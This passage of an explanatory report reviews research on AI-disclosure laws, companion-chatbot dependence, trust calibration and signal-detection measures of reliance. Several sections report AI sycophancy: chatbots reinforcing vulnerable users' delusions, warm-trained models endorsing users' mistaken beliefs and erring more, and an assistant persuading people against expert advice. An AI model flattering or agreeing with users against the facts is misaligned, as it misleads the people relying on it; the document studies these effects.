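Young children are the clearest example of people who may not know what they are talking to. ConnectSafely's *AI Isn’t Human, But It Can Feel as Though It Is* cites a 2026 assessment of AI-powered toys in which Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises families, concluded that young children "cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people". This makes the first step of the causal chain plausible for them. The second step is harder, since a child who cannot tell an AI from a person may not understand a notice that uses the word "AI". SB 1119 addresses this by requiring language and a format appropriate to a child. But it covers everyone under 18, and a 16-year-old's ability to tell an AI from a person is closer to an adult's than to a young child's.

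Senator Steve Padilla wrote both California bills, and their supporters wanted more than notices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) lists Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition among the groups that called the second bill's protections essential for children, while industry associations objected to the compliance burden. The American Psychological Association has also encouraged developers to build in notifications, according to Kokal.

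Supporters of reminders might also want to protect people with delusional beliefs. Dohnány and colleagues, in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that a chatbot's tendency to agree and a vulnerable person's own biases can reinforce each other, so that the person's belief grows firmer, the relationship with the chatbot seems deeper, and other people drift away. A label identifying the chatbot as an AI would help someone who believed that a human was secretly writing the replies, but it would not contradict someone who believed that the chatbot was a conscious AI with a message for them, or that it had confirmed a conspiracy. For these users, a chatbot that stopped agreeing would address the problem more directly.

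The idea that awareness fades over a long session is reasonable but untested. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 404 people in which longer sessions were associated with more problematic use, and problematic use with more loneliness. This is a reason to encourage breaks, but it is not evidence that people forget that a chatbot isn't a person. New York's reminder also comes only after three hours, so someone who talks to a companion for 40 minutes every evening would see the state's daily notice but never the reminder, however dependent she became.

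Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, question the assumption that people turn to AI for emotional support deliberately. As their title suggests, people may drift into it through routine use. These users would still know they were talking to an AI, but they might not have noticed how often they now asked it for comfort. A reminder that the chatbot is an AI wouldn't show them this, but a message about their own use could, for example by giving the number of evenings they had spent with it that month.

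The strongest argument for disclosure is that people have a right to know whether they are talking to a person, even if the answer changes nothing about how they feel or behave. Laestadius agrees, and told Kokal that a chatbot should never lie about its status and that companies should not market one ambiguously. The right to know supports a clear notice at the start and an honest answer whenever someone asks. It gives much less support to scheduled reminders, because a company that has told people the truth, and has done nothing since to suggest otherwise, does not deceive them by not repeating it.

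### The trial that is missing

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned users of companion chatbots to receive repeated reminders or none. The closest precedent is a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT. It measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. People who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it at the start became more dependent, so a trial of reminders should measure both beforehand.

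Such a trial should recruit adults who already use a companion most days. Everyone would see a notice at the start, so that nobody was deceived. Half would also receive a regular reminder that the companion was an AI, and, independently, half would receive a regular suggestion to take a break. Comparing the four combinations would separate the effect of the information from that of the interruption. California's reminder for minors combines the two. The trial could not run in New York, where a group without reminders would be illegal.

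To have an 80% chance of detecting Ibrahim and colleagues' minimum effect of 0.15 standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 700

Because each reminder would go to half the participants, 1,400 people would be enough to test both. If dependence at the start correlated at 0.7 with dependence at the end, measuring it at the start and adjusting for it would roughly halve the number needed. The trial should last months, because people who notice a reminder in the first week may no longer notice it by the tenth.

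To test whether harm depends on the subject of the conversation, the software could also choose at random, each time a reminder was due, whether to show it or wait. Researchers could then compare what people wrote in the next few minutes with and without the reminder, in both emotional and casual conversations. They would look for signs of distress and for whether people confided more, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo predict.

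A trial of this size could still miss rare harms. If reminders caused a crisis in one user in a thousand, there would be about a 50% chance that a group of 700 people included no such case. An ethics committee would also probably exclude the people most at risk. Laestadius told Kokal that the major chatbot companies have the data needed to study them, and that ideally the companies would share it with researchers and commit in advance to publishing the findings, whatever they are.

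## Can disclosure bring people's trust into line with how reliable a system is?

A chatbot can mislead people who feel no attachment to it. Someone who asks about a medicine or a tax rule might accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. A notice is useful to these users if it helps them judge which answers to act on.

### Trust in competence, trust in intentions, and reliance

A customer may think that a car salesman knows a lot about cars but will say anything to sell one, so she trusts his competence but not his intentions. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction for chatbots. Cognitive trust is based on judgments of competence, predictability and reliability. Affective trust, which other researchers call emotional trust, comes from emotional bonds, apparent kindness and repeated good experiences.

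People can also rely on a system without much trust of either kind, for example because checking its answers would take too long. In the experiment with the flattering chatbot, warnings lowered trust without clearly changing people's judgments, so trust ratings are a poor substitute for recording what people decide.

### Accepting fewer answers or choosing better ones

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 80 of them are right. A user who can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones accepts 90% of each. She accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and rejects 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones. If a sound decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, she makes 74 of them.

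A label then makes her warier, and she accepts 70% of answers, still regardless of quality. She wrongly accepts only 14 answers but wrongly rejects 24, so her sound decisions fall to 62.

Suppose instead that the chatbot marks 20 of its answers as doubtful, and 12 of those are wrong. If she rejects the marked answers and accepts the rest, she makes 84 sound decisions.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates these two kinds of change. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) defines sensitivity as how well someone tells signal from noise, and bias as a general tendency to report a signal too often or too rarely. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to advice from an AI. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that a person accepts, and the false alarm rate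 is the share of incorrect advice that she accepts. The usual formulas are:

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the person accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A more negative c means she is more willing to accept answers in general.

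| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Sound decisions (of 100) | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 72 | 18 | 74 | 0 | −1.28 |
| A label that makes her warier of every answer | 56 | 14 | 62 | 0 | −0.52 |
| Marks on doubtful answers | 72 | 8 | 84 | 1.53 | −0.51 |

The label and the marks make her almost equally cautious, but only the marks improve trust calibration, which has to hold case by case and not just on average. If she accepted 80% of answers at random, her acceptance rate would match the chatbot's accuracy, but she would make only 68 sound decisions out of 100. Accepting every answer would give her 80. Becoming warier of every answer increases the number of sound decisions only when a system is wrong more than half the time.

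Counting decisions this way treats both mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. The label prevents 4 wrong acceptances and causes 16 wrong rejections, so it is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (2025) gives a realistic example from AI pill checking, where a false alarm may cause a minor disruption but a missed error may mean that a patient gets the wrong medicine. A user who rejects a right answer may also look it up and find that it was right, losing only some time.

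Altay and Gilardi's label on news headlines worked like the label in the example. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a more direct appeal for caution. Participants sorted images with advice that supposedly came from an AI, and the advice got worse partway through. The researchers told some participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. According to TRR 318, the research programme behind the study, these instructions did not improve performance and tended to worsen it.

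### Does seeing a mind in a chatbot make people rely on it?

One argument for AI labels is that people who see a chatbot as a conscious being will believe too much of what it tells them. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested this with 410 US adults in July and August 2024. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants' answers, so it was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were.

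They also rated, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of each of 20 mental states. The ratings fell into two groups, much like agency and experience in the survey by Gray and colleagues. Ratings averaged 59 for "intelligence", which covered capacities such as memory, reasoning and planning, and 12 for "experience", which covered feelings such as happiness, fear and guilt.

People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more feeling took it slightly less often. A separate rating of consciousness had a weak negative correlation with advice-taking (−0.10), and the data favoured no correlation over a positive one by about 50 to 1. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, which would make it a poor source of facts.

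People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also tended to say they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they tended to rely on its advice slightly less when making decisions in the same experiment. A researcher who had asked only about trust would have missed this difference and concluded that seeing a chatbot as conscious makes people rely on it.

These are correlations, and few participants attributed much feeling to ChatGPT, so the result for experience depends heavily on a minority. Feelings are also no help with population figures, whereas someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband may give its advice more weight if she thinks it understands heartbreak. For factual questions, the experiment suggests that a notice saying a chatbot has no feelings would do little to reduce reliance, because reliance was correlated with perceived intelligence. *Presenting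 Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) indicates that a company's description of a system can change people's beliefs about its mind, but this would matter for factual advice mainly if it changed how intelligent the system seemed.

Participants were also poorly calibrated. They changed their answer in 58% of the cases where the advice disagreed with them, yet their accuracy barely rose (from 62.7% to 63.1%). These averages imply that they accepted roughly 60% of the correct advice that contradicted them and 57% of the incorrect advice. People who received better advice did not accept it significantly more often, and acceptance did not fall between the first 20 questions and the last 20. Participants had little basis for judging the advice, because it gave only a choice, without reasons, and nobody told them whether their final answers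 were right.

### Voice, "I" and warmth

Designers can make a chatbot seem more or less human without changing what it knows. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans questioned a simulated language model. It answered in text alone or in text and speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". Saying "I" raised accuracy ratings in only one of the subject areas tested. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 1,530 people aged 18 to 78. Adding speech made the system seem more human-like and more accurate to every generation, but saying "I" had no general effect.

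A voice doesn't make an answer more accurate, so people have no good reason to believe a spoken answer more. But both experiments measured ratings, and the results of Colombatto and colleagues give us reason not to assume that people's decisions would match their ratings.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) recorded the decisions of 407 people in the UK on whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants decided before and after talking to an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Some talked to a warm version that used praise and emojis, some to one that explained everything in terms of their job or hobbies, some to one that did both, and the rest to a plain one.

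Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, with no detectable difference between the four versions of the assistant. Unexpectedly, warmth or tailoring alone made the assistant less persuasive by about 7 points out of 100, as measured by people's confidence in the experts. The two together made it about as persuasive as the plain version. People who trusted the assistant's competence more were more likely to follow it, but emotional trust did not predict their decisions.

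Yazan and colleagues conclude that users are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. The experiment can't support that, because the assistant always spoke second and answered questions, while the experts gave only a written assessment. A human critic with the same arguments might have changed just as many minds. The budget question also had no correct answer, so the experiment could measure reliance but not whether it was misplaced.

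In another experiment, *The Decision to Verify* (2026), the same three researchers asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones, in either a neutral or a warm style. Participants could check anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

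When the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to agree with the warm version (p = 0.030), which the researchers present as a sign that warmth causes overreliance. But warmth had almost the same estimated effect when the chatbot was right, although that result just missed significance (p = 0.057). In both cases, it roughly doubled the odds of agreement. In signal detection terms, warmth seems to have changed people's bias (how readily they agreed) rather than their sensitivity (how well they told right answers from wrong ones). People with more general trust in chatbots also agreed more with both right and wrong answers.

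Whether the chatbot was right also made no detectable difference to whether people checked its answers. Of the participants, 82 consulted a source other than an AI for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. A label that prompted everyone to check one more answer might therefore help little unless it also showed which answer needed checking.

### Alternatives to an identity label

An AI-identity label contains no information about which answers are wrong. Researchers have tried several measures that might do better.

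| Measure | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Wording that expresses uncertainty | People agreed with the system less often |
| A warning that the AI makes errors | People took over less of the AI's bias |
| An explicit reminder to verify answers | People accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones |
| A few minutes' reading about ChatGPT | No clear change in accepting wrong answers, and more rejection of right ones |
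| A two-hour workshop | Students judged AI answers more accurately |
| Fewer human-like cues | No detectable change in decisions in one experiment, and less agreement with wrong answers in another |
| A less warm model | Fewer errors by the model, with no test of users' reliance |

#### Confidence and error rates

*The Decision to Verify* describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answered medical questions with help from an AI that sometimes sounded unsure. People were less likely to agree with its answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. Searching the web also helped, but people with access to the AI still answered fewer questions correctly than people without it.

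Lower agreement is an improvement only if the system sounds unsure when it is likely to be wrong. In the invented example, marking 20 doubtful answers raised sound decisions from 74 to 84 because 12 of the marked answers were wrong. If the chatbot had marked 20 at random, only about 4 would have been wrong, and a user who rejected them would have made 68 sound decisions. Displayed confidence can therefore make calibration worse, so developers would have to test it against the system's actual errors before relying on it.

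Knowing a system's error rate for a particular task can help people decide whether to use it for that task, though it can't identify which answers are wrong. Suppose someone working alone answers 70% of questions correctly, both about history and about local bus routes, while a chatbot is right 80% of the time about history and 55% of the time about bus routes. On 100 questions of each kind, she would get 140 right by herself and 135 by always following the chatbot. If she knew both of the chatbot's rates and used it only for history, she would get 150.

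The closest experiment tested a warning that the AI could err, not disclosure of its error rates. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), participants classified samples with help from a biased AI. The warning reduced how much of the AI's bias they adopted, and 93% of those who received it noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others. It didn't clearly change how common they thought the errors were. The two groups' estimates averaged 24% and 21%, respectively.

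People also need a reason to use such information, but motivation helps only to a limited extent. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports on a 2026 experiment with an AI model chosen because it usually got the questions wrong. People answered 27% of the questions correctly without the AI's answer and 9% with it. Paying people for accuracy raised the 9% only to 16%.

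#### Lessons about AI

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four of the recommendations were wrong. Before the puzzles, 19 students spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The others read only a short introduction.

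| | Short introduction | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 56% | 49% |
| Accepted right recommendations | 81% | 63% |
| Sound decisions | 62% | 57% |

Students who read the full text accepted significantly fewer right recommendations (p = 0.025), but the fall in wrong recommendations accepted was not significant. On these averages, they became warier without getting better at spotting errors. Students who took longer over a decision also accepted fewer recommendations, both right and wrong.

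With 36 students, the experiment can't establish that such lessons fail. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 27 points in accepting wrong recommendations to a rise of about 13, so a large benefit is possible. Puppart and Aru also cite more encouraging results. A five-minute text in a 2023 study reduced both kinds of mistake, and so did the explicit reminders to verify answers in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). In a 2021 experiment, people relied less on an AI's errors after reading a short warning that it performs worse on unfamiliar data. They could learn from that warning when to be careful, which people usually can't from general advice about chatbots.

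More teaching may also help. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a study of 116 students, those who had taken a two-hour workshop judged an AI's answers to science questions more accurately. Knowing what to look for in an answer is probably more useful than knowing that chatbots make mistakes. Feeling knowledgeable isn't enough. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who rated their own AI literacy higher trusted the assistant's competence less but followed its advice more.

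Teaching people to ask better questions can also change what the AI says. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) found that when users included their own mistakes in a conversation, the mistakes spread into the AI's advice and lowered the quality of the final work. Training in AI literacy and prompting made the AI less likely to copy users' incorrect rankings, but their errors still affected its answers. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that the systems also need to change.

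#### Changing the model

A company can narrow the gap between trust and reliability by making the system more reliable. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) show how an apparently harmless change of style can make a system less reliable. They had GPT-4o rewrite about 3,700 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer tone, keeping the content the same, and trained five language models on the results. They then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

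The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. Training three of the models on cold, concise replies produced no general decline in accuracy, so the cause was probably the warmth and not the extra training. Instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

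The researchers tested models, not users, but the worked example suggests how users might be affected. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 80% to 73% and a user still accepted 90% of its answers, her sound decisions would fall from 74 to about 68 out of 100. She would also be less likely to notice the errors. In the population quiz, people had an occasion to reconsider only when the advice disagreed with them, and a model that endorses a user's mistaken belief removes that occasion.

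The plain assistant in the flood-barrier experiment was at least as persuasive as the others, so removing warmth isn't a complete solution. A plain style is safer mainly if it comes with fewer errors. Making the model more accurate is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on users noticing, remembering and correctly applying information.

### When people disclose their own use of AI

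Disclosure can also lower trust in a person. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) studied what happens when people reveal that they used AI in their work. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Even people who knew AI well and frequently used it reacted this way.

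Trust in a person who uses AI is different from trust in a chatbot. Labelling a chatbot lets users know that it is a machine, but a professor who discloses that she used AI to grade is telling students how she chose to do her job. Students may feel that she owes it to them to grade their essays herself, even if the AI's grades are just as accurate. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, meaning whether people see the conduct as proper. Trust still fell when the disclosure was reworded or made mandatory. The results therefore don't show that AI labels make people distrust AI systems. They also don't show whether people got better at telling careful AI-assisted work from careless work, because average trust could fall either way.

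Disclosure may not always lower trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested disclosures of AI use in news writing with different levels of detail and found that not all of them lowered readers' trust.

Where disclosing the use of AI lowers trust, people have a reason to hide it. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann warn that being found out later seems to reduce trust even more than disclosing does. Suppose that disclosure would lower a client's trust in a designer by 20 points and exposure would lower it by 30. If she cared only about the client's trust, she would disclose only if she thought the chance of exposure was above two in three. When many people hide their use of AI, readers and clients can no longer assume that work without a label was done without it.
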